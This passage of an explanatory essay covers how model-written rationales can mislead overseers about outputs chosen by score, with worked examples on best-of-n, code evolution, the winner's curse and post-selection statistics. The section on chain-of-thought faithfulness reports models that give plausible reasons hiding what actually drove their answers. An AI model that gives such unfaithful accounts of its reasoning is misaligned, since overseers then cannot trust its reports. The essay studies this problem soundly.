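# Model-Written Reasons for Outputs Chosen by Score

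## How a filter chooses an output and a model explains it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write prose and code on request. Many systems built around such models collect several outputs, score each one, and deliver only the one with the highest score. Engineers call the simplest form best-of-n, where n is the number of outputs drawn. Each output being scored is a candidate, and the rule that keeps or drops candidates by their scores is a filter.

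A language model then often writes a rationale, which is a few sentences of reasons for the surviving output. The overseer, a person or another model that has to judge the output, receives both. People use this arrangement to write software, tune the instructions they give to models, look for scientific hypotheses and draft research papers. When the filter uses only scores, the score determines which candidate survives, but the rationale reads like the reason for the choice. How much this misleads the overseer depends on what the overseer wants to know.

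### Eight programs and a paragraph

Suppose a firm wants a program that finds duplicate entries in its customer list. Its system sends the same request to a language model eight times. The model picks its words partly at random, so it returns eight different programs, labeled A to H. The system runs each program on forty test lists whose duplicates the firm already knows and counts the lists that the program handles correctly.

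| Program | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct lists, of 40 | 29 | 33 | 31 | 34 | 27 | 36 | 35 | 30 |

The system keeps F and deletes the other seven. It then gives F to a language model and asks it to explain the choice. The model writes that the system chose F because F converts names to a standard form before comparing them, which handles accents and stray capitals, and because the code is easy to maintain. We assume that both statements about F's code are true and that D and G also convert names to a standard form. The firm's reviewer receives F and the explanation, but not the selection record, which consists of the table and the rule "keep the highest count".

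The system kept F only because F scored highest of the eight outputs on this test. Ease of maintenance did not affect the choice. Standardising names affected it only through the score, and cannot explain why F beat G, because G also standardises names. The reviewer might instead ask why the model generated F, which depends on the model's training, the wording of the request and chance, or why F performs well, which depends on F's code and the kind of errors that customer lists contain.

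The paragraph is a decent answer to the question about performance, but it also passes for an answer to the question about selection. This is partly because the request to "explain the choice" assumes that reasons produced the choice, and the reply repeats that assumption by using the word "because". The assumption is usually safe with people, since a colleague who recommends a program and lists its merits has normally weighed them. The losing programs are also gone, so the reviewer can't see that two of them had the merit the paragraph cites. Checking may make the mistake worse. The reviewer opens F, finds the standardising step where the paragraph says it is, and becomes more confident in a claim about the choice that the check didn't test. The reviewer will probably believe that a messier program would have lost, and won't know that F won by one list in forty.

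### Checking whether F works, and why

Researchers have two standard tools for the question about performance. The first is held-out data, which nobody has used to produce or choose the candidate. The forty test lists no longer qualify, because the firm used them to choose F. The candidate that scores highest of eight on a noisy test has usually been lucky as well as good, which statisticians call the winner's curse. So the firm runs F on 200 fresh lists. If F gets 168 of them right, the firm should expect it to get about 84% right in use, not the 90% in the table. The fresh lists stay held out only until somebody uses them to decide between F and another program.

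The other tool is ablation, which means removing one part of a system and seeing whether the results change. The firm deletes the standardising step and runs F again on the fresh lists. A fall from 168 to 110 would mean that much of F's performance depends on the step, as the paragraph claimed. A result of 166 would suggest that the paragraph was wrong about why F works, even though F does contain the step it describes. But the result could also hold up because another part of F does the same job once the step is gone. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a second route to an answer can take over when researchers block the first.

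Ablation can also address the question about selection, if the rationale is what gets removed. If we delete the paragraph and run the filter again, F will still survive. We don't need to run the experiment in this example, because the paragraph was written after the choice. But if a model writes its reasons before the scoring, and those reasons shape the candidate, the result isn't obvious and someone has to test it.

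### Sober's classroom

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the standard illustration of the difference between explaining a selection and explaining the thing selected in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). In his example, every child in a room reads at third-grade level because the school admitted only children who passed a reading test at that level. The admission rule explains why the room contains only third-grade readers, but not why Sam, one of the children, reads at that level. Explaining that requires looking at Sam's lessons, parents and books. Sober was writing about natural selection, which on this view explains why a trait is common in a population but never why a given animal has it.

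Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends the view with a different case. Rose's preference for blue-eyed partners explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes. He had them before they met and would have them even if her taste were different.

F is in Thom's position. The filter explains why the firm received a program that scores 36, since it passes on whichever program scores highest. It does not explain why F itself scores 36, because F's code was complete before the filter ran. People who cite Sober usually want to show that selection does not explain the traits of individuals. Rationales tend to produce the opposite mistake of treating Sam's lessons as the explanation of the admissions list. The lessons do explain how Sam came to pass. But a child who had learned to read in some other way would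 also have been admitted, and an excellent pianist who could not read would have been rejected.

Witteveen's account also requires an answer to "why this rather than that?" to respect the question's presuppositions. "Why did the system keep F rather than G?" presupposes that both programs existed and that only one could survive. An answer must therefore cite a difference between F and G that, if reversed, would have reversed the result. A score of 36 against 35 meets this requirement, but standardised names do not.

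One objection to Sober's view comes from a case Tim Lewens described in 2001, in which selection maintains the surroundings that an individual needs to develop a trait. Selection then seems to help explain why the individual has the trait. Witteveen replies that this is a developmental explanation in which selection is one ingredient. The objection doesn't apply to the eight programs, because all eight existed before any scoring. Many systems, however, run in rounds and put the survivors of one round into the request for the next. In those systems the filter does help explain what a later candidate contains, in the way Lewens described, whether or not one calls the explanation developmental.

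### Faithful and plausible reasons

Researchers who study explanations of language models have two terms for what went wrong with the paragraph about F., plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give an example close to the firm's system, in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text to go with a decision the model has already made. Such training favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. They add that when legal consequences depend on an explanation, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their second paper of that year, *Aligning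 Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was right.

For an output that a filter kept, "the process" could mean the process that wrote F or the process that kept it. The writing happened inside a language model, where nobody can observe it directly. The filter is a line of code that finds the largest of eight numbers. A rationale could be perfectly faithful to how the model wrote F and still not explain why the filter kept it. Nearly all research on faithfulness concerns hidden processes like the first, for which a rationale is hard to verify. The filter's choice is recorded, so anyone who has the selection record can compare the rationale with it.

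Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, asks how much credit a model deserves for such an account. He discusses language models that predict human decisions, such as choices between gambles, and write accounts of them. He distinguishes three achievements that people conflate. A model earns credit for prediction if it gets the choices right on new cases, and for generating rationales if its accounts are coherent and psychologically literate. Credit for explaining a decision requires evidence that the account tracks what actually produced the decision, and this evidence must rule out weaker systems that would have done equally well.

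One of the weaker systems on Wang's list is a generator that writes its reasons after someone has told it the outcome. The model that praised F is such a generator, so its paragraph counts as a rationale but not, so far, as an explanation of the choice. One check Wang proposes is to swap the outcome, which here would mean telling the model that G won. If it then writes an equally persuasive paragraph for G, neither paragraph carries information about the choice. People do poorly on such tests too. In experiments Wang cites, researchers covertly switched what their subjects had chosen, and the subjects gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

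Wang partly accepts the pragmatic reply that a text explains a decision well enough for a user if it helps that user understand or contest the decision. This seems right for an engineer who maintains F and wants to know how it handles names. The reply is not much help to a reviewer who has to decide how far to trust the choice.

### A working test of "misleading"

A rationale misleads about a choice if it makes a reader worse at predicting which candidate the system would have kept under different scores.

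The test adapts a principle from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. They show an observer a model's answer to one question and ask what the model will answer to a slightly different one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If the observer is right in a share a₀ of cases without the explanation and a₁ with it, the normalised gain is

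gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

A gain of 1 means the explanation removed every error, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative number means it increased errors.

Suppose the firm's reviewer sees the code of all eight programs and eight altered score tables, each with a different program on top, and predicts which program the system would keep for each table. Without the paragraph, the reviewer guesses the top scorer in six of the eight tables. After reading that the choice depended on standardised names and easy maintenance, the reviewer gives the scores less weight and gets only three right. The gain is (0.375 − 0.75) / 0.25, or −1.5, so the paragraph misleads. If the reviewer had ignored it and still got six right, the gain would be zero, and the paragraph would be useless for this purpose but harmless. If the paragraph were replaced with the sentence "the system kept the highest scorer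 of eight on forty test lists", the reviewer would get all eight right, a gain of 1.

The paragraph's usefulness for prediction depends on why the scores change. The altered tables simply assigned new scores. Suppose the firm instead draws forty new lists, runs the programs again and hides the results. The new scores then depend partly on the code, so the paragraph may be of some use. A reviewer who has learned from it that standardised names matter will choose D, F or G, and should do better than someone who guesses among all eight. A true account of performance can therefore have some predictive value for selection. But the paragraph still gives no basis for choosing between F and G, and its remark about maintenance is still misleading.

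The result also depends on who reads the explanations. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as observers, while Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar two-phase experiment with both human users and model judges in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of checking on a large scale. Its system finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, proposes a cause, edits the prompt to test it and measures the effect over 30 new responses. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues mark predictions right or wrong using only the measured effects of such edits, not the written explanations,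 which they describe as often compelling but in many cases probably partly incorrect.

### How faithful models' written reasoning is

Most of the evidence concerns a model that gives reasons for its own answer, usually in a chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before answering. The modern discussion goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern. When the team biased the models towards wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers without ever mentioning the position of the options.

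In 2025, Anthropic researchers repeated the exercise on models trained specifically for reasoning, planting the answer in the prompt as a hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also report a study that traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

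These experiments establish that unfaithful reasoning happens, and not only in contrived prompts, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Barez and colleagues themselves cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models are swayed by planted cues increasingly rarely, which leaves such tests with little to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the more general point that every measure of faithfulness is a proxy, and that results vary with the task and the model.

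Task difficulty accounts for some of the variation. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, inserted an error in one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the written step had not determined it. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. The kind of error mattered little, since changed numbers rarely led to a wrong answer in school arithmetic but did so in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. The models were small, and the method shows only whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it mirrors the computation. Still, the pattern agrees with other work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).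 In that work, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and can be "performative" when the model already has an answer and keeps writing.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, every model's explanations helped observers predict its behaviour, with gains of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to predict wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

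So a model's reasons for its own answers are informative on average but unreliable in any single case, and many people rely on them case by case. Barez and colleagues had a model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought. By its classification, 217 had a method or safety argument that depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. Among medical papers, the figure was 14 of 35. Barez and colleagues want people to keep reading the chain of thought, since it can reveal a model's bad intentions even when it omits much else, but they want anyone who offers it as an explanation to test it first.

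A rationale for a filter's choice starts from a weaker position than any of these, because the model that writes it did not make the choice. In a comparison close to this situation, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain dropped by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (for the GPT-5 family, from 35.9% to 31.7%), so the unrelated models' explanations kept most of the predictive value. That is encouraging only where the explainer and the chooser would weigh the same facts about a patient or an employee in roughly the same way, as two language models may well do. The firm's filter compared eight counts and did not weigh any such facts.

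## Agent designs chosen on noisy test scores

The firm's system scored its eight programs only once. When a system filters programs in repeated rounds, engineers call it code evolution. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (published in *Nature* in 2024) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) used code evolution to find new mathematical constructions. In 2025, Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind.

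### How code evolution works

A run starts with a simple program for the task. A language model receives the program and its score and writes a changed version. An evaluator, which is ordinary code, runs the new version and scores it. The system stores the new program and its score in an archive, then draws "parents" from the archive for the model to change next. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times and returns the program with the highest score.

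Much of the engineering goes into choosing which programs become parents. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes several rules, one of which ranks the programs by score and draws the program of rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). If α is 0, every program has the same chance. If α is 1 and the archive holds ten programs, the best one is chosen 34% of the time and the worst 3%. ShinkaEvolve also keeps several separate populations, asks the model to combine programs, rejects new programs that closely resemble old ones, and sends more requests to the language models that have recently produced improvements.

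At regular intervals, another model component summarises the recent programs and their results, identifies strategies that the successful ones seem to share, and turns them into recommendations. ShinkaEvolve adds these to later prompts. They are rationales because they explain why programs did well, and unlike the paragraph about program F, they can influence what the next candidates contain. They don't affect the scoring, so a program written on bad advice survives if it scores well.

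### Two simple baselines

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether elaborate search explains what such systems discover. (Risi works at Sakana AI, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there.) They compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that each fit in a single file of code, using nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

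One baseline is plain best-of-n, with up to 2,000 programs per problem. The other, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, adds them and their results to the prompt, and generates 20 more. After ten rounds it starts over. Because the three programs are picked at random regardless of score, selection by score happens only at the end, when the winner is chosen.

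Each method could spend $20 on each problem, and all of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same sparse prompts. Best-of-n matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Four of the problems show the range of results:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Best-of-n | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack 26 circles in a unit square, largest sum of radii | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
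| Fit spheres around an equal sphere in 11 dimensions, largest number | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Place 11 points in a triangle, largest minimum area | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality, smallest bound | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The AlphaEvolve figures come from its own paper and probably from a much larger budget, so they are only a reference. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a luckier run might have changed the count. ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling had similar average ranks (1.9 and 1.8). Results in other fields were similar but not uniform. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard scheduling and routing-type puzzles. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a purpose-built system on six, while best-of-n did at least as well as that system on only two. These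 comparisons between search procedures do not show whether an agent that reasons from stated hypotheses would do better than repeated sampling.

### A correct score with a wrong reason

The scores in these nine problems are exact. For the circles, a program returns 26 centres and 26 radii, and a short checker confirms that no circles overlap or cross the edge of the square. The checker measures the sum of the radii without noise, so the winning sum isn't inflated, however many programs the system tried. An overseer can accept it without knowing anything about the selection record.

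The reasons for the result can still be wrong. Lange and colleagues credit their record packing to three innovations in the evolved program, including careful placement of circles at corners and edges and the use of SLSQP, a standard numerical optimiser. But ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this problem, which Gideoni and colleagues reprint, already recommended placing circles at corners and edges and named SLSQP as a tool. ShinkaEvolve reached the record packing in three of three runs with that prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that left out the hints. So some of the apparent discoveries came from the people who wrote the prompt. Three runs per prompt is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the prompt clearly overlaps with the credited innovations.

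When Gideoni and colleagues gave the same expert prompt to the baselines, both found worse packings than they had without it (2.626 for best-of-n and 2.621 for sequential sampling). The researchers suspect that the prompt's writers had tuned it to the mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Saying that the prompt contained good mathematical advice would therefore also be an incomplete explanation.

A better score can also come from restating the problem, as happened with the uncertainty inequality, which concerns how tightly a function and its frequency spectrum can be confined at once. Before AlphaEvolve, the best bound from the original formulation was 0.3523, and every method in the table lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand so that programs could adjust more coefficients without numerical trouble. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines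 reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Restating the problem improved the bound many times more than searching had, and the choice of search procedure hardly mattered. Crediting any one of the three procedures with the new bound would therefore misidentify the cause, even though that procedure did reach the bound.

### Agent designs picked on 90 trials

When the candidate is an agent design, it cannot be checked exactly. The design, called a scaffold, is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question. It might request three solutions, ask for a critique of each, and combine the solutions. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the design's score does too.

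Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to find agent designs for the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each design could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. The evaluator ran each design three times on the 2024 questions, giving 90 answers per design. The winning design uses seven calls. Three "experts" with different styles each solve the problem, a sceptical reviewer checks each solution, and an editor writes the final answer. Lange and colleagues say that the review stage significantly improves the solutions, and report that the design beat majority voting, in which the model answers the question several times and the most common answer is chosen.

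Gideoni and colleagues compared this design with the winners of two other searches, best-of-n over 50 designs and an older system called ADAS. They used the 2024 questions for selection and the 2025 questions as held-out data. All three winners lost more than 10% in accuracy between the two sets. Majority voting, which nobody had selected by score, lost only about 5%, so harder questions may not fully explain the winners' drop. The winners also did worse than majority voting on the 2025 questions.

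Gideoni and colleagues also ran the winning designs ten times on the same 2024 questions that had been used to select them. Accuracy was lower than the searches had reported, and harder questions can't explain the drop because the questions were the same. With the better measurements, the chance that a run of ShinkaEvolve's design would beat a run of the best-of-n design was 0.49. The long account of experts, reviewers and editors describes the winning design correctly, but part of the performance it was supposed to explain was luck.

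### How large the winner's curse is

The size of the overstatement follows from a short calculation. Suppose n designs all have the same true accuracy μ, and the test adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. Design i then scores

Xᵢ = μ + σZᵢ,

where the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each score is right on average. The filter keeps the largest one, and since every design has the same μ and σ, the largest score belongs to the design with the largest Zᵢ. Its expected value is

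E[max Xᵢ] = μ + σκₙ, where κₙ = E[max(Z₁, …, Zₙ)].

To find κₙ, write Φ(z) for the probability that one draw falls below z and φ(z) for the normal density. All n draws fall below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ. The derivative of this, nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹, is the density of the largest draw, so

κₙ = ∫ z · nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

κₙ is 0 for one design, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

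If 20 designs each answer correctly half the time, and each is scored on 90 independent trials, the standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 90), or 5.3 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above 50%, or about 60%. A single design would reach 60% only about 4% of the time, but the best of 20 does so about half the time. Choosing the top scorer loses no accuracy, since the designs are equally good, but it leads people to believe wrongly that the winner gets 60% and that something in its code accounts for the extra ten points.

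The overstatement in the winning score grows slowly as more designs are tested. Going from 20 designs to 100 raises the expected winning score to about 63%. Adding trials also reduces the overstatement slowly, since halving it takes four times as many trials per design.

Real designs are not equally good, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the true accuracies are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation s, and each design's noise is independent, the expected overstatement is

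κₙσ² / √(s² + σ²).

When the spread of the designs' true scores (s) equals the spread of the test noise (σ), at 5.3 points, the highest-scoring of twenty designs scores 64% on average but has an average true score of 57%. Half of its 14-point lead over the average design is therefore real. When s is much larger than σ, the overstatement nearly disappears because the highest-scoring design is usually the best one.

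The AIME searches also differ from the example in that every design answered the same 30 questions three times. Those 90 answers carry less information about new questions than answers to 90 different questions would. But an unusually easy set of questions raises all the designs' scores together, and this shared noise doesn't affect which one wins. The 60% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate the inflation in any of the three searches.

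The amount by which test scores overstate accuracy varies widely. Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when versions were judged on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. They also found overstated scores in GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. When GEPA was used to improve a prompt for sorting bank customers' queries, the score on its 16 validation questions rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

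Public rankings of models show a milder version. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, when 173 models had entered. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of these tasks, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling for the size of the sets, they estimated that the leaders' 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

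### Correcting the winner's score

Post-selection inference is a field of statistics with several methods for drawing conclusions about a winner from the same data used to choose it. The result is usually a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repetitions.

Suppose the best of the twenty designs got 54 of its 90 trials right, or 60%. The ordinary 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 49.9% to 70.1%. This works for a design chosen in advance. But if all twenty designs are equally accurate, the winner's interval contains the true accuracy only about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰), because in the other 40% the best score is more than 1.96 standard errors too high.

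The Bonferroni correction widens the interval enough to hold for all twenty designs at once, and therefore for whichever one wins. It divides the 5% allowance for error by 20, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 3.02 and gives an interval of 44.1% to 75.9%. The method needs only the number of candidates and the standard error. However, Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, cite a proof that a slightly narrower interval, here 45.1% to 74.9%, is still valid. A more serious problem is that both intervals are centred on a score that is probably too high. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, show that any method that only widens the interval evenly around such a score has to make it very wide to compensate.

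Bonferroni's guarantee is also an average over all the designs that might have won, so the method can be less reliable when the filter has chosen badly. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a case with one truly superior candidate and many equal inferior ones. Bonferroni intervals meant to be right 90% of the time were right 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when an inferior candidate had won.

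Conditional intervals correct for this by taking into account that the winning design must have outscored the runner-up. The method compares the winning score with a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's score. If the runner-up got 45 of 90, the conditional interval is 47% to 70%, close to the ordinary one. If the runner-up got 52 of 90, the interval is 13% to 69%. The lower end drops so far because winning scores from a much weaker design would also bunch just above the runner-up's score, where this one lies. With a runner-up at 53, the lower end falls below zero and the interval is almost uninformative. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, cite a proof that the average length of such intervals is infinite.

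*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) presents a hybrid method that limits how wide the interval can get. The method first builds a very cautious interval that holds for all candidates at once with 99.5% probability. It then applies the conditional calculation, assuming the true value lies inside that interval, and adjusts the error allowance for the small chance that it doesn't. With the runner-up at 52, the resulting interval is about 41% to 70%.

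| Method | 95% interval for the winner's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignores the selection | 49.7% to 70.3% |
| Bonferroni | 44.1% to 75.9% |
| Conditional, runner-up at 52 of 90 | 13% to 69% |
| Hybrid, runner-up at 52 of 90 | 41% to 70% |

The hybrid, too, guarantees coverage only on average over possible winners. Andrews and colleagues think this is the right default, while Neufeld and colleagues think scientists should normally want the conditional guarantee. A company that runs hundreds of searches and wants its reported scores to be right overall can use the average guarantee. An overseer judging a single design has more reason to want the conditional one, but will often find, as here, that the scores are too close for it to be useful. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, offer a compromise in which the system picks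 the winner partly at random, with higher scores more likely to win. In their main simulation, this lowered quality only slightly, and the older conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs.

All of these methods need the selection record. Bonferroni requires the number of candidates, and the conditional and hybrid methods require the other scores as well. An overseer who sees only the winner and a paragraph of reasons can't apply any of them.

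Testing the winner on fresh data is simpler. If it gets 150 of 300 new trials right, the ordinary confidence interval of 44% to 56% is valid, whatever happened during the search. But fresh data is expensive. Evaluating one AIME design typically costs $1 to $10, and Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing a score's standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 runs per question, over twenty times the usual number.

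They therefore propose an evaluation cascade, which scores every design on a small set and then re-scores only the most promising ones on a larger set. Running 90 trials on each of the twenty designs and then 300 new ones on each of the top four takes 3,000 trials, half the 6,000 needed to run 300 on every design. If the system picks the final winner using only the new trials, the expected winning score falls from 60% to about 53%. It stays above 50% because the last step still picks the best of four. With a cascade and a comparison that uses the whole spread of each design's scores, best-of-n found a design that held up on the 2025 questions and did about as well as majority voting with ten answers.

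One can also hold back part of the existing data, but the filter then chooses with less information. Andrews and colleagues use the example of JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. In simulations based on it, choosing the best site on half the data lowered the true benefit of the chosen site by an average of $514 per person, about 26%. A small amount of fresh data can also leave estimates imprecise. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain.

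Correcting the winning design's score does not turn a bad choice into a good one. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish the error in the winner's score from regret, the amount lost by not picking the truly best option. In their simulations, no method was best for every purpose, but picking the highest scorer usually minimised regret. A team can therefore reasonably deploy the top-scoring design while doubting that its score is accurate.

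### Reasons formed after seeing the scores

An unbiased score for the winning design doesn't explain why it won. Suppose a person or a model looks for an explanation by comparing the twenty designs. The designs vary in ten unrelated features, such as whether they include a reviewer. Each feature is present in ten designs, and none has any effect on the score. The average score of the designs with a given feature will still differ from the average of those without it, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Across the ten features, the largest difference will be about 4 points, and the chance that at least one passes the usual test of statistical significance is about 40%.

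Like the winning design, the reason "designs with a reviewer score 4 points higher" was selected from a set of candidates, and the selection used the same scores that are then cited to support it. Statisticians call this double dipping. Neufeld and colleagues give an example from biology in which researchers sort cells into groups by the activity of their genes, then test whether the groups differ in the activity of a gene. In simulated data with no real groups, intervals meant to be right 90% of the time were right only 37% of the time, because the sorting had created the differences that the test then found.

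A language model that writes a rationale after reading the scores is in the same position, and it can consider far more than ten features. We usually can't count the explanations it might have given, so we can't apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error allowance by that count. ShinkaEvolve's recommendations have this weakness, and so does a theory that a model writes after a search has found a profitable pattern in share prices. Running ShinkaEvolve with and without the recommendations would show whether they improve the search, but not whether they are true, since a mistaken recommendation might help by making the next programs more varied.

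Correcting the winner's score doesn't show why the design won. Suppose fresh trials confirm that a design with a reviewer gets 57% where the average design gets 50%. The reviewer may be responsible, or the design may do better because it calls the model seven times while the others call it twice. Both reasons fit the corrected score equally well. To choose between them, someone has to state the reason first and then collect new data to test it, for instance by replacing the reviewer's calls with extra solutions and running both versions on new questions. For the AIME design, majority voting is a rough version of that control, since it uses its calls only for repetition. Majority voting did better than the design on the 2025 questions, which counts against the reviewer having given the design an advantage over simple repetition.

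Testing a reason can take much more work than checking a score. If adding a reviewer raises accuracy from about 50% to 53%, an experiment needs about 4,400 independent trials of each version, with and without the reviewer, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Running both versions on the same questions usually reduces that number, but 90 trials would still be far too few.

JOBSTART shows how a reason can fail even when the score was sound. One of its 13 sites, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, while the other 12 had little effect. The US government then had 12 new sites copy the San Jose programme. Their participants earned $1,135 less than the comparison group, a difference within the margin of error. San Jose was the best of 13 noisy results, but it was so far ahead that the conditional and hybrid corrections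 for the winner's curse changed its estimate by at most $3. The centre had also done well in a separate trial. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the benefit at San Jose was real and that the later sites failed to reproduce it.

The results undercut the assumption that the programme's design, as the government understood it, had produced the benefit. The four new sites that followed the design most closely did no better than the rest. The replication's evaluators pointed to San Jose's close ties with local employers and its high-wage labour market, among other things. Those explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and testing them would take another trial.

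## Finance papers that give one result four theories

The evaluators of the San Jose replication offered a few explanations for one surprising result. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), the finance professors Novy-Marx and Velikov had a language model explain about a hundred results, several times each, and turned every explanation into a complete academic paper. They presented the exercise partly as a warning.

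The results concern signals, numbers that researchers compute from a company's accounts to try to predict how its shares will do. To test a signal, they rank companies by it and measure how much more the shares at one end of the ranking earned per month than those at the other. They divide the average difference by its standard error to get a t-statistic. If a signal predicts nothing, its t-statistic will still be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

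### From 31,460 signals to 96

Novy-Marx and Velikov formed their signals mechanically. Each divides one accounting item, or the yearly change in that item, by another. They then removed signals in stages:

| Requirement | Signals left |
|---|---|
| None | 31,460 |
| Not a duplicate | 29,315 |
| At least 30 companies at every date | 25,852 |
| Data up to December 2023 | 19,834 |
| At least 360 months of data | 17,074 |
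| Significant with companies in ten groups | 7,102 |
| Also significant with five groups | 1,249 |
| Also with group boundaries set by New York Stock Exchange companies | 808 |
| Also with larger companies weighted more heavily | 640 |
| Also after subtracting what six well-known return patterns explain | 183 |
| Also after accounting for the most similar published signals | 96 |

About 850 of the 17,074 signals would pass the first significance test by luck alone, and 7,102 passed. Company accounts therefore seem to contain information about returns, although many signals are near-copies, so lucky passes would come in clusters. The evidence for any single surviving signal is less secure, because the threshold stayed at 1.96 throughout, whereas a Bonferroni correction for 17,074 attempts would raise it to about 4.7. The tests also used the data up to the end of 2023, which left no later years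 for a check.

For each signal that passes, the screening shows that companies with high and low values of the signal earned different average returns in the past, and that neither the six patterns nor the most similar published signals account for the difference. None of the tests involves a theory of why the returns differed.

The surviving signals also resemble one another. The working paper lists 95 signals, although its text gives the total as 96. Of those listed, 37 track the yearly change in a company's common stock and 22 track the change in its long-term debt issuance. Within each group, the signals differ only in what they divide that change by, yet each received its own name and set of theories.

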